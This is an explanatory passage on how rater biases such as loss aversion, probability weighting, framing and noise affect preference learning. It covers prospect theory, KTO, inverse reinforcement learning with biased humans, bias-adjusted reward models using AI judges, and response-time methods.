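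To test whether such beliefs affect people's choices, Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a self-driving car that drove well, a video of one that crashed, or no video. The participants then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more strongly than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other is. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

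The study is fairly small, with 46 people per group after quality checks. It also used only answers in which people said they were extremely confident. Since the videos may have affected confidence too, this filter could have made the groups less comparable. The crash may also have made people more worried about road safety in general. However, participants who saw it wrote more critical comments about the car's skills, according to GPT-4's ratings.

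No one could have told from the labels alone whether any of these people were mistaken, because extra caution is right if the car really does tend to crash. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend showing raters a sample of the current system's behaviour before they start. The sample should be representative, because showing only the car's best drives could shift the labels just as easily.

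## Can loss aversion and distorted probabilities be recovered from risky choices?

A rater may favour a cautious self-driving car because they doubt its skill, because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains, or because they give a small chance of a crash more weight than its probability warrants. Economists can measure loss aversion and distorted probabilities from choices between gambles, but they need information that preference labels on text don't include.

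### The three parts of prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed that people judge outcomes as gains and losses, not by the total wealth they end up with. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the version that most researchers now use. It has three parts:

- The reference point is the outcome that counts as neither a gain nor a loss. It is often what the person has now, but it can be what they expected to have.
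- Loss aversion multiplies the value of every loss by a factor, λ. A λ of 1 means no loss aversion.
- Probability weighting replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is usually too high for rare events and too low for likely ones.

The formulas are

value of a gain = (size of gain)^a

value of a loss = −λ × (size of loss)^a

weight on probability p = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If a is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. To value a gamble with one gain and one loss, we multiply each value by its weight and add the results. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for a, 2.25 for λ, and, for g, 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these estimates, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 13%, and a 95% chance gets 79%.

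The estimates came from pairwise choices by twenty-five graduate students. For each gamble, the students chose between it and each of seven sure amounts, then between it and each of seven more closely spaced amounts, which showed roughly what the gamble was worth to them. Such choices are unusually informative because the experimenter states the stakes and probabilities and can change one number while holding the others fixed.

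### Five explanations of one choice

Suppose someone accepts a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 exactly half the time. If value is linear and both outcomes get equal weight, the $200 gain must balance λ times the $100 loss, so λ is 2. (Sensitivity, β, doesn't matter here, because the log-odds are zero.) At least four other explanations fit the same choice, but they make different predictions about two further questions:

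| Explanation | Coin toss for $400 or $100, or a sure $200? | Gain needed to balance an even chance of losing $10 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 2, with current wealth as the reference point | Coin toss | $20 |
| No loss aversion, but each extra dollar of wealth matters less | Indifferent | $10.51 |
| The worse outcome gets twice the weight of the better one | Indifferent | $20 |
| λ = 3, with a reference point $50 above current wealth | Coin toss | $10 |
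| A fixed reluctance to gamble (a negative η) | Indifferent | $110 |

The fourth person had been expecting $50, so refusing the gamble feels like a loss. The second row assumes a utility curve on which adding the same amount to every outcome never changes a choice. A person with that curve would refuse a gamble with even chances of losing $145 and winning a prize, however large the prize, which is hard to believe. The economist Matthew Rabin made a more general version of this point in 2000.

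No two rows give the same pair of answers, so the two questions separate all five explanations. But this works only if the reference point doesn't change. Someone with a λ of 2 who starts to treat the sure $200 as already theirs will see the first question as a chance to win $200 or lose $100, and will be indifferent, like the person in the third row.

Tversky and Kahneman's participants were closest to the first row. To accept an even chance of losing $25, $50, $100 or $150, they required a median possible gain of $61, $101, $202 or $280, respectively. In another question, they required a possible gain $62 larger to accept a possible loss $30 larger. When the experimenters added $70 to the amounts so that nobody could lose anything, participants required only $29 more to accept the same $30 reduction in the lower payoff.

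The estimate of λ still depends on the rest of the model. The median answer of $202 for a $100 loss implies a λ of 2.02 if value is linear and the weights are equal, but 1.72 with Tversky and Kahneman's median curvature and weights. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96, with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.10. An earlier meta-analysis of 17 studies of gain–loss lotteries found 1.31, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024).

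Gambles with only gains or only losses can't identify λ. In a choice between a sure loss of $50 and an even chance of losing $100, λ multiplies the value of both options, so it doesn't affect which is better. A larger λ does make a noisy chooser more consistent, but a higher β would do the same.

Even a well-measured λ may not reflect how much people dislike losses. In *Simplicity Equivalents*, Oprea (2022) asked people to value sure payments that he had split into pieces to look like lotteries. Their valuations showed apparent loss aversion and probability weighting, often as strong as with real lotteries, even though the payments involved no losses or probabilities. People who showed these patterns were also more likely to show them with real lotteries. If apparent loss aversion comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth, there is a stronger case for correcting it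 than if people simply hate losing.

### Insurance and mistaken beliefs

Outside the laboratory, people usually have to judge probabilities for themselves. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) studied 4,170 American households that bought car and home insurance. Each household chose its deductibles, the amounts it would pay itself on a claim. The researchers used company records to predict each household's chance of making a claim.

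Suppose a household has a 5% chance of a claim and would pay up to $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500, even though the cut saves it only $25 on average. The household may treat the 5% as 10%, or it may use the correct 5% but find large losses disproportionately painful because its utility is curved. In the first case it would pay up to another $25 to cut the deductible from $500 to $250, and in the second only $18.61. A third deductible therefore lets us separate curvature from distorted probabilities.

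Barseghyan and colleagues estimated that households treated a 2% risk of an insurance claim like 8%, a 5% risk like 11% and a 10% risk like 16%. Loss aversion measured from current wealth can't explain this, because every outcome is a loss. Loss aversion measured from what households expected to pay could make claims seem more likely, but if it were strong enough to turn 2% into 8%, it would turn 10% into about 38%, not the estimated 16%. It could still play a part alongside probability weighting, but the data can't show how large.

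The data also can't distinguish probability weighting from mistaken beliefs. A household that acts as if a 5% risk were 11% may know the true figure and give it extra weight, or may believe the risk is 11%. Telling the household the true risk would help if its belief was mistaken, but might make no difference if it already knew the figure.

With only one possible loss, choices cannot distinguish probability weighting from mistaken beliefs about risk. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, show that gambles with at least three outcomes can separate them if the ranking of the outcomes differs between options. A mistaken belief about a particular event, such as a burglary, stays the same whatever the deductible, but in the standard theory of probability weighting, the weight depends on whether the event is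 the worst outcome or a milder one.

When a customer faces two risks of 5% each, the weighting curve from the insurance study gives the costlier loss a weight of about 11% and the other about 4%. Raising one deductible above the other therefore gives that loss much more weight, which pushes people towards equal deductibles. In simulations of 5,000 customers, the correlation between the two deductibles was 0.70 with probability weighting and 0.05 with mistaken beliefs. The paper didn't apply the test to real customers.

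Another approach is to tell people the probabilities. *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2019) measured survey respondents' probability weights with paid lotteries. The more people overweighted unlikely outcomes, the less diversified their investments were and the more they tended to pick stocks that resemble lottery tickets. Dimmock and colleagues argue that these choices reflect preferences, not a poor grasp of probability. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows how varied menus of insurance plans can separate risk preferences from risk types without assuming that customers' beliefs are accurate.

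### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

Uncertainty can make preferences easier to infer. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If tests always settled the diagnosis, any sensible doctor would treat exactly the patients who were having heart attacks, and we would learn nothing about how the doctor weighs a missed heart attack against an unnecessary treatment.

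When the diagnosis is uncertain, the best rule is to treat every patient whose probability of a heart attack is above some threshold. If the doctor starts to treat at 20%, a missed heart attack must be four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions we need to observe is at most

log(2 / chance of failure) / (density of cases near the threshold × desired precision)

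If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 185 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, we need about 1,850. If none of the cases are uncertain, we can't locate the threshold this precisely however many decisions we have.

The result assumes that we know the true probability for each patient, that only the two kinds of mistake matter, and that the doctor minimises expected loss. Under further technical conditions, Laidlaw and Russell relax the last assumption for doctors who ignore some of the evidence, even if we don't know which evidence. They leave prospect theory to future work, so the result doesn't cover a doctor who weights a 5% risk as if it were 11%, as the insurance customers did. Such a doctor might start to treat patients at a true risk of 5%. We would then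 conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor actually considers it about 8 times as bad.

### What labels on text leave out

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that recommends a savings account to one that recommends shares. We don't know how much money they imagine, how likely they think the market is to fall, or whether they would count a return below inflation as a loss. They are also judging advice for somebody else, so they won't bear any loss. The 60% could come from loss aversion, probability weighting, pessimism about shares, or a sound view of what most users need.

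A doctor's threshold is informative because we can order the cases by probability. Pairs of answers have no such scale unless whoever collects the data creates one, for example by writing answers that recommend bets with stated odds and stakes. Even then, the measured loss-aversion coefficient λ might not apply to answers about medicine or code.

Raters could also use the other answer as their reference point, which makes loss aversion hard to distinguish from a bias towards the first answer. Suppose A is more accurate by 1, B is clearer by 0.5, and raters compare the second answer they read with the first, giving double weight to anything they would lose by choosing the second. If they read B first, A's log-odds are 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and they choose A 50% of the time. If they read A first, its log-odds are 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and they choose it 82% of the time. Raters with no loss aversion,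 a β of 1.5 and a bias that adds 0.75 to the first answer's log-odds would choose A at the same rates. Pairs with larger trade-offs could separate the two explanations, but only if we could measure accuracy and clarity on a common scale.

Using AI judges instead of people would change the loss aversion in the preference data as well as the cost of collecting it. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine language models money gambles and estimated loss-aversion factors from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people.

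### What KTO borrows from prospect theory

One training method for chatbots takes its name from Kahneman and Tversky, which makes it easy to assume that it corrects for raters' loss aversion. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, train on single answers that carry a label of good or bad. When they have only pairwise data, they count each preferred answer as good and each rejected one as bad. Training then maximises the total of

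value of a good answer = G × S(k × (r − reference point))

value of a bad answer = B × S(k × (reference point − r))

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the chatbot is to give the answer than it was before this training. S is the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model, and k sets its steepness. The reference point is roughly the average r over the chatbot's own answers, so it comes from the chatbot, not from a rater. KTO leaves out probability weighting because people don't see the full range of answers a chatbot might give.

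G and B take the place of λ, but developers choose them rather than estimating them from raters. Both are 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. When good and bad examples differ in number, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving the good ones 1 to 1.5 times as much total weight as the bad ones. That is the reverse of loss aversion, and they chose the range because it worked well on benchmarks. But for tasks such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving bad examples more weight.

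KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on pairs, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Developers still use it, for example in *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual. KTO works well with G and B equal, so its success is not evidence that raters are loss-averse. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

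They also prove that pairwise preferences alone do not identify the values in their model. Suppose the reference point is fixed at zero and two answers have rewards of 2 and 1. Subtracting 1.5 from both gives 0.5 and −0.5. This shift doesn't change any Bradley–Terry prediction, as the first section explained, but it turns the second answer from a gain into a loss.

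## Does modelling raters' biases improve what is learned?

KTO's loss function is based on a theory of bias, but the method includes no test of whether raters have that bias. Other researchers have modelled biases to recover what people want despite their errors. In simulations, this works well when the model of the bias is right. A wrong model can give worse results than ignoring people's behaviour altogether. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated people.

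### Biases as changes to a planning equation

Much of the early work studied people who act step by step, not raters who compare answers. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, started from the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfectly rational planner values a situation:

value of a situation = the highest, over all actions, of the average of (reward now + discount factor × value of the next situation)

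Each bias in their study changes one part of this equation:

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, or number of steps considered | Lower | Myopia |
| Probabilities of the next situation | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are | Optimism |
| Probabilities of the next situation | Likely outcomes seem almost certain | Illusion of control |
| Reward | Losses count for more than equal gains | Loss aversion |
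| Choice of the highest value | Better actions are only more probable | Noisy rationality |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it. In small random environments, an observer who knew the exact bias watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions. For every bias except loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias let the observer learn more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

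A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver has to merge into traffic, and the observer tries to work out which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. With a shorter horizon, a driver who cares a lot about speed leaves the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merge. The short-sighted driver's behaviour therefore reveals more:

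| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the observer gives the true reward | Similarity of inferred and true rewards, by a second method (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

With four possibilities, 25% is what the observer would have guessed without watching at all.

Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational rater always picks the better answer, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10. A noisily rational rater with a β of 1 picks it 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and almost always when the gap is 10, so we can estimate the gap from how often the rater picks each answer. A known bias can also provide information about the gap when a rater makes no random errors. If we know that the rater adds 2 to the value of whichever answer appears first, and the rater still picks A when B appears first,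 then A must be better by more than 2.

### The cost of a wrong bias model

These gains depend on the observer knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume noisy rationality instead, its inferences were worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting probabilities.

In one example, a person can walk to a small reward nearby or a larger one further away. The person looks only four steps ahead, so doesn't see the larger reward and walks to the small one. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. More examples of the same behaviour would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

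However, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength often still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even the wrong model of short-sightedness helped, such as assuming a low discount factor when the person really had a limited planning horizon, or the other way round.

Mistaking one kind of bias for another can be more serious. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still finishes late because they underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

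Corrections to pairwise labels carry the same risk. In the second section, for example, a correction for elaborate wording lowered accuracy on real summaries.

We also can't assume that an observer could discover the bias. Biechy and colleagues call whether one could the prior question to the one Chan and colleagues studied. As the second section explained, Biechy and colleagues conclude that an observer who sees only choices can't discover fixed misperceptions.

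### Learning the bias along with the reward

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from behaviour instead of assuming one. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts a person's moves. The behaviour came from simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some of these people were naive or sophisticated about temptation, as in Evans and colleagues' lunch example. Others were myopic, and others were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them.

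Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans in the same way in all similar tasks. That still leaves the possibility that the person is trying to get the lowest score on a reversed set of rewards. To exclude it, they used one of two further assumptions:

- The learner knows the rewards in some tasks. In the experiment it knew them in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, learned the planner from those and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000.
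- The person is close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They judged each set of inferred rewards by how much true reward an optimal planner would collect by following it. The table gives averages over the five biases, as a share of the maximum:

| What the learner assumed | Biased people without random errors | Biased people with random errors |
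|---|---|---|
| People are optimal | 86% | 55% |
| People are noisily rational | 75% | 84% |
| Rewards are known in most tasks | 87% | 93% |
| People are close to optimal | 87% | 85% |
| Only that people plan in the same way across tasks | 3% | 3% |

Learning the bias clearly helped only when people made random errors and the learner knew most of the rewards. Otherwise, it did about as well as the better of the two simple assumptions. That still has some value, since an analyst may not know which assumption is better.

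The neural network also introduced its own errors. When the person was optimal, an exact planning calculation achieved 98% of the maximum reward, compared with 86–89% for the learned planners. The exact calculation still achieved about 95% with biased people who made no random errors, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal. A learner can score well on this task by finding the best square, even if it misses most other details of the person's rewards.

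The last row of the table shows the identification problem in practice. The network correctly predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves on new maps without the near-optimal starting point, and 64% with it. Yet the model that predicted behaviour better had inferred almost worthless rewards. A developer who chose between bias models by how well they predicted raters' choices could likewise pick the one that had inferred worse rewards.

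### How accurate does the model need to be?

No model of human error will be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the model produces only a small error in the inferred reward.

In the worst case, modelling raters' biases doesn't improve what is learned. Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, then for any assumed model and any dataset, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward is very different from the one inferred. In their proof, this person greatly overvalues only the actions that appear in the data and those very close to them. They consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

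Their more hopeful result is a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between assumed and actual choices

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure from the third section, and c measures how sharply the probability of a choice responds to the reward. The result requires c to be above zero everywhere. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which going up is the best move when the unknown reward is low or high but not in between.

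We can see why c matters from pairwise labels. If a bias we left out of the model raises the probability that raters choose one option from 50% to 52.5%, the inferred reward difference changes by 0.1. If it raises the probability from 99% to 99.9%, the difference changes by 2.3, because a probability near 100% barely changes with the reward.

Hong and colleagues found no sign of the worst case in their experiments. Errors in the inferred reward stayed small when the model of the human was nearly right. This held in grid worlds, where simulated humans had myopia or an illusion of control, and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They also recorded ten people playing the game, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate these players. As they moved the assumed model step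 by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation, the estimate of where the player was trying to land improved.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are much less hopeful. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a learned reward function that ranks possible courses of action very differently from the true one.

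For example, suppose a room gives a reward of 900 on entry and a penalty of 1,000 on exit, and everyone who enters must leave one step later. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 values the later penalty at −900, so the two cancel and the room doesn't affect their behaviour. With a factor of 0.91, the room has a net value of −10, which could outweigh all the other rewards.

The two papers differ mainly in which rewards they allow. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were right, and each of their experiments had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones with huge amounts that cancel out. Restricting the rewards may avoid Skalse and Abate's result, but only if the restricted set includes the true reward.

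Comparisons between single answers avoid the problem with discount factors, as the section on short-sightedness explained. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong constant β is also harmless, because it only rescales the rewards. For the same reason, choosing a better constant β can't correct a bias.

### Tests with people

Tests with real people are less common than simulations. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning methods published between 2012 and 2024, fewer than half of which had been tested on people other than their authors.

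Knox and colleagues did use human comparisons, in the delivery game described in the section on short-sightedness. Their regret model, the better predictor of people's choices, also tended to produce rewards that led to better play. This is evidence that a more accurate model of raters can improve what a system learns. But the regret model assumes that people judge the quality of decisions instead of their immediate results. That isn't a mistake, so the finding doesn't show that anyone can correct a bias.

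### Why a fixed β can't overrule a biased majority

Horter and colleagues tested a correction for cognitive biases on pairwise labels. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions that psychologists or AI researchers had designed to bring out biases. The first set, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, and the second, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases.

In a classic question of this type, a description suggests that a woman called Linda is a feminist. Many people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter and colleagues paired the correct answer to each question with the answer a biased person would give.

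They simulated the raters. For each question, the training data contained three labels that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the sound answer. Horter and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, to choose the answers with higher rewards. The results on 2,900 test questions from CogBias were:

| Model | Sound answers |
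|---|---|
| Before training on the labels | 42.4% |
| After training with a fixed or random β | About 1.7% |
| After training with β adjusted for each label | 67.6% |

The models with a fixed β almost never chose the sound answer, even though a quarter of the labels favoured it. The reward model learns from the majority of labels to score the biased answer higher, and the language model then chooses the higher-scoring answer nearly every time.

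Changing a fixed β can't prevent this. To match the labels, the reward model must give the biased answer a 75% chance of winning, so

β × (reward of biased answer − reward of sound answer) = log 3 ≈ 1.1

The biased answer is ahead by 1.1 when β is 1 and by 11 when β is 0.1, and no positive β puts the sound answer ahead.

Horter and colleagues instead give each label its own β, based on an AI judge's estimate of how likely the chosen answer is to reflect a bias. On CogBias the formula was

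β = 1 / (1 + e^(−30 × (0.4 − bias score)))

A label with a bias score of 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a score of 0.5 gets 0.05, so a small difference in the score can largely determine whether a label counts. The sound answer wins if its one label has more than three times the β of each biased label. With these two values, the best fit puts the sound answer ahead by about 2.6.

The adjustment has to depend on which answer the rater chose. In a test on BRU, Horter and colleagues based β only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias. All four labels for a question then had the same β, and accuracy was 9.4%, close to the 9.9% with a fixed β. When β depended on the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6%.

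A separate β for each rater would help only if some raters were less biased than others and we could tell which. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) learns each rater's competence together with the rewards, but doesn't model irrelevant factors such as position. Raters who share a bias agree with one another, so a method that infers competence from agreement could wrongly rank them as the most competent.

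Lowering β can only make a label count for less, so if every label favoured the biased answer, no positive values of β would put the sound one ahead. Subtracting a default term (η) could, but we would need to know how large the bias was. Subtracting a bias of 2 from the observed log-odds of 1.1 would give −0.9 and reverse the majority's choice, while subtracting 0.5 would leave that choice in place.

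### Where the correction got its information

In Horter and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge identified which answers were biased, because the labels don't show this. On CogBias the judge was another version of Mistral-7B, which saw both answers in both orders and had to choose the more biased one. One answer was sound and the other was biased by design, so this was nearly the same as asking which answer was right.

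The results with different mixtures of labels make the judge's role clearer:

| Biased labels for each sound label | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When the labels are evenly split, they give no information about which answer is better, and a fixed β does about as well as chance. The adjusted model reached 82.7% accuracy. On a separate set of questions, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs, so the model seems to have learned roughly what the judge could already detect. Adding more biased labels lowered the model's accuracy, and with five biased labels for each sound one, it was barely better than chance.

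A useful comparison would be to train on the judge's verdicts alone, without the raters' labels. The paper compares its method only with fixed and random values of β and with the untrained model, so its results don't show that the raters' labels added anything.

The judge also required labelled examples, because for some biases it tended to pick the wrong answer. Horter and colleagues used 20 examples of each bias, or about 580 for CogBias, to find these cases and reverse the judge's scores. The method must also know which bias each question is about. They chose the threshold of 0.4 and the steepness of 30 by testing which values best separated sound from biased answers on validation questions, which again required the right answers.

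The correction failed for biases the judge couldn't recognise. For the 21 biases on which the judge's accuracy was above 85%, adjusting β raised the share of sound answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that a poor judge did not make these results worse, but the models with a fixed β chose the sound answer less than 2% of the time overall, so the share could not have fallen much.

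They also added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%, and found that the changes to β still did more good than harm on average. This check compared the values of β without retraining the model. When biased labels outnumber sound ones by three to one, a small average advantage may not reverse the majority.

A better judge doesn't guarantee a good result either. On BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the biased answer 98% of the time, but the trained model chose the sound answer on only 49.2% of test prompts. That was well above the 9–10% with a fixed β, but not significantly above the untrained model's rate. BRU has only about 160 training questions and 21 test questions, so the model may have had too few training examples.

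Some results suggest that the method works more widely. Qwen3-8B, another small model, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias after training. The model trained on BRU also scored higher than the untrained one on CogBias questions about anchoring (44.3% against 37.7%), although both scores were below the 50% expected from random guessing. Training on CogBias did not significantly change Mistral-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness.

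Real preference labels would be a harder test, because the simulated raters were wrong three times out of four on every question and each question had a known sound answer. When a real rater prefers a gentle answer to a blunt one, the judge has to classify that preference as bias or good taste, and it may have biases of its own. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that treating an AI judge's preferences as if they were people's can make the learned reward diverge from what people want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding raters' stated choices risks paternalism, which a later section discusses.

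## Which extra measurements make a bias identifiable?

Horter and colleagues' AI judge supplied information that the labels lacked. Data collectors can also get more information from the raters by timing them, repeating questions, mixing in questions with known answers or changing the task. Forced failures and feedback in hindsight, discussed in earlier sections, are further examples. Each addition helps distinguish some explanations of the labels but not others.

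### What a 60% majority leaves open

Suppose a rater who sees the same pair many times chooses A 60% of the time. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, explain that we can conclude the rater prefers A only if we assume something about the noise. In their model, the difference in value that a person sees between two options fluctuates, and the person's preference is the average difference. If A usually seems slightly better but B sometimes seems much better, the average can favour B.

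In one example, someone chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. Their attitude to risk varies, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. They never value the sure payment more than 0.83 above the gamble, but they sometimes value the gamble 2.31 above the sure payment, so on average they value the gamble 0.05 more. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors are symmetric, which excludes cases like this where the option chosen more often has the lower average value.

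Response times can replace that assumption because people usually decide faster when they see a larger difference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A is at least as good as B on average if, for every time limit t,

share of B choices made within t ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × share of A choices made within t

where p is the overall probability of choosing A. In other words, A must be at least level with B among the choices made within any time limit. Here are two cases in which A wins 60% of the time:

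| Time limit | A chosen within the limit | B chosen within the limit, if B choices are slow | B chosen within the limit, if B choices are fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| 10 seconds | 35% | 18% | 34% |
| 20 seconds | 55% | 33% | 39% |
| None | 60% | 40% | 40% |

If the B choices are slow, A leads at every response time, so A is better regardless of the shape of the noise. If they are fast, B leads at 5 seconds, and the condition doesn't establish which option is better. The people who chose B may have felt strongly about it.

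The condition can never overturn a majority, because A must also pass with no time limit, when all choices are counted. In the gamble example neither option would pass, since the fastest choices would mostly favour the gamble while the total favours the sure payment. With response times we would avoid the wrong conclusion in that example, but we still couldn't infer which option people prefer.

### Close, or just noisy?

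If we assume symmetric errors, response times can also help separate a small reward difference from a low β. Suppose raters choose C over A 80% of the time and C over B 75% of the time. With a constant β, the Bradley–Terry model assigns B a higher reward than A because raters choose C over B less often.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues instead use how long raters took to choose C. For each pair, they find the time within which raters made the fastest (1 − p)/p of those choices, where p is now C's share of all choices in the pair. That fraction is a quarter against A and a third against B. If errors are symmetric, each of these times corresponds to a momentary difference exactly twice the average one, so we can compare the times directly. If they are 9 seconds against A and 6 seconds against B, the shorter time means that C's average lead over B is larger. A is therefore better than B, and C won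 less often against B only because those choices were noisier.

Xing also examined response times in the tilted-bar experiment. Across 31,854 choices, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while its response time carried 0.035 bits. (The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds carries 1 bit.) Response times therefore add information about the size of the difference that the choices lack, but very little per judgement.

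Xing argues that we need response times to tell whether a comparison is hard because the answers are close in quality or because the difference between them is hard to see. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because its large differences were also easy to see. A rater who overlooks a dangerous mistake in a fluent answer might take just as long as one who compares two equally good answers.

The same data include eye movements. For a given true difference, each extra second a participant spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as a one-step improvement in that bar. This resembles a default term (η) that an eye-tracker could measure. But people may look longer at an option because they have already started to favour it.

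### Training on response times

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to train a reward model. The method sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to give the faster ones larger reward differences. It uses only the order, and only within groups such as one rater's comparisons, so it doesn't matter that some people read faster than others.

In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well. A control with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the timing. However, the simulator built in the link between response speed and strength of preference. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on language models, they measured strength by agreement between annotators instead of response times. The results therefore show how much data response times could save if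 the link holds, but not whether it holds for people who read chatbot answers.

Several things can break the link:

- Distraction slows people down at random. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their condition still works for standard models if this extra noise is unrelated to the choice.
- Long answers take longer to read. That doesn't matter when we compare people who judged the same pair, but it does when we compare one pair with another.
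- Raters who earn a fixed amount per comparison have a reason to hurry. A careless click on the first answer then looks like a strong preference for it.

### When a bias changes the speed too

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, adapted the condition to surveys where many people each answer once. They cite later work in which response times improved predictions of choices between gambles. They first tested the survey method on 1,102 people in the UK, using questions whose results they could predict. When two lines differed in length by 2%, 49% of people picked the longer one, and the method detected no preference. At 4%, 67% picked it, and the method's results clearly favoured it.

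Another test of the response-time method used Tversky and Kahneman's well-known question about two policies against a disease. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 76% of participants chose the policy with the uncertain outcome. When it described the same outcomes as lives saved, only 26% did. The method indicated a clear preference for the uncertain policy in the first group and for the certain one in the second.

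Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani count this result as a success because the method recovered a known effect. It is also a warning for anyone who hopes to remove framing effects, because response times made both answers look like real preferences.

The method defines a preference as the average difference people see, so it can cast doubt on a majority made up of many weak choices. But if every rater adds the same bonus to long answers, the average shifts and the method counts the bonus as part of the preference. Raters then choose long answers more often and more quickly.

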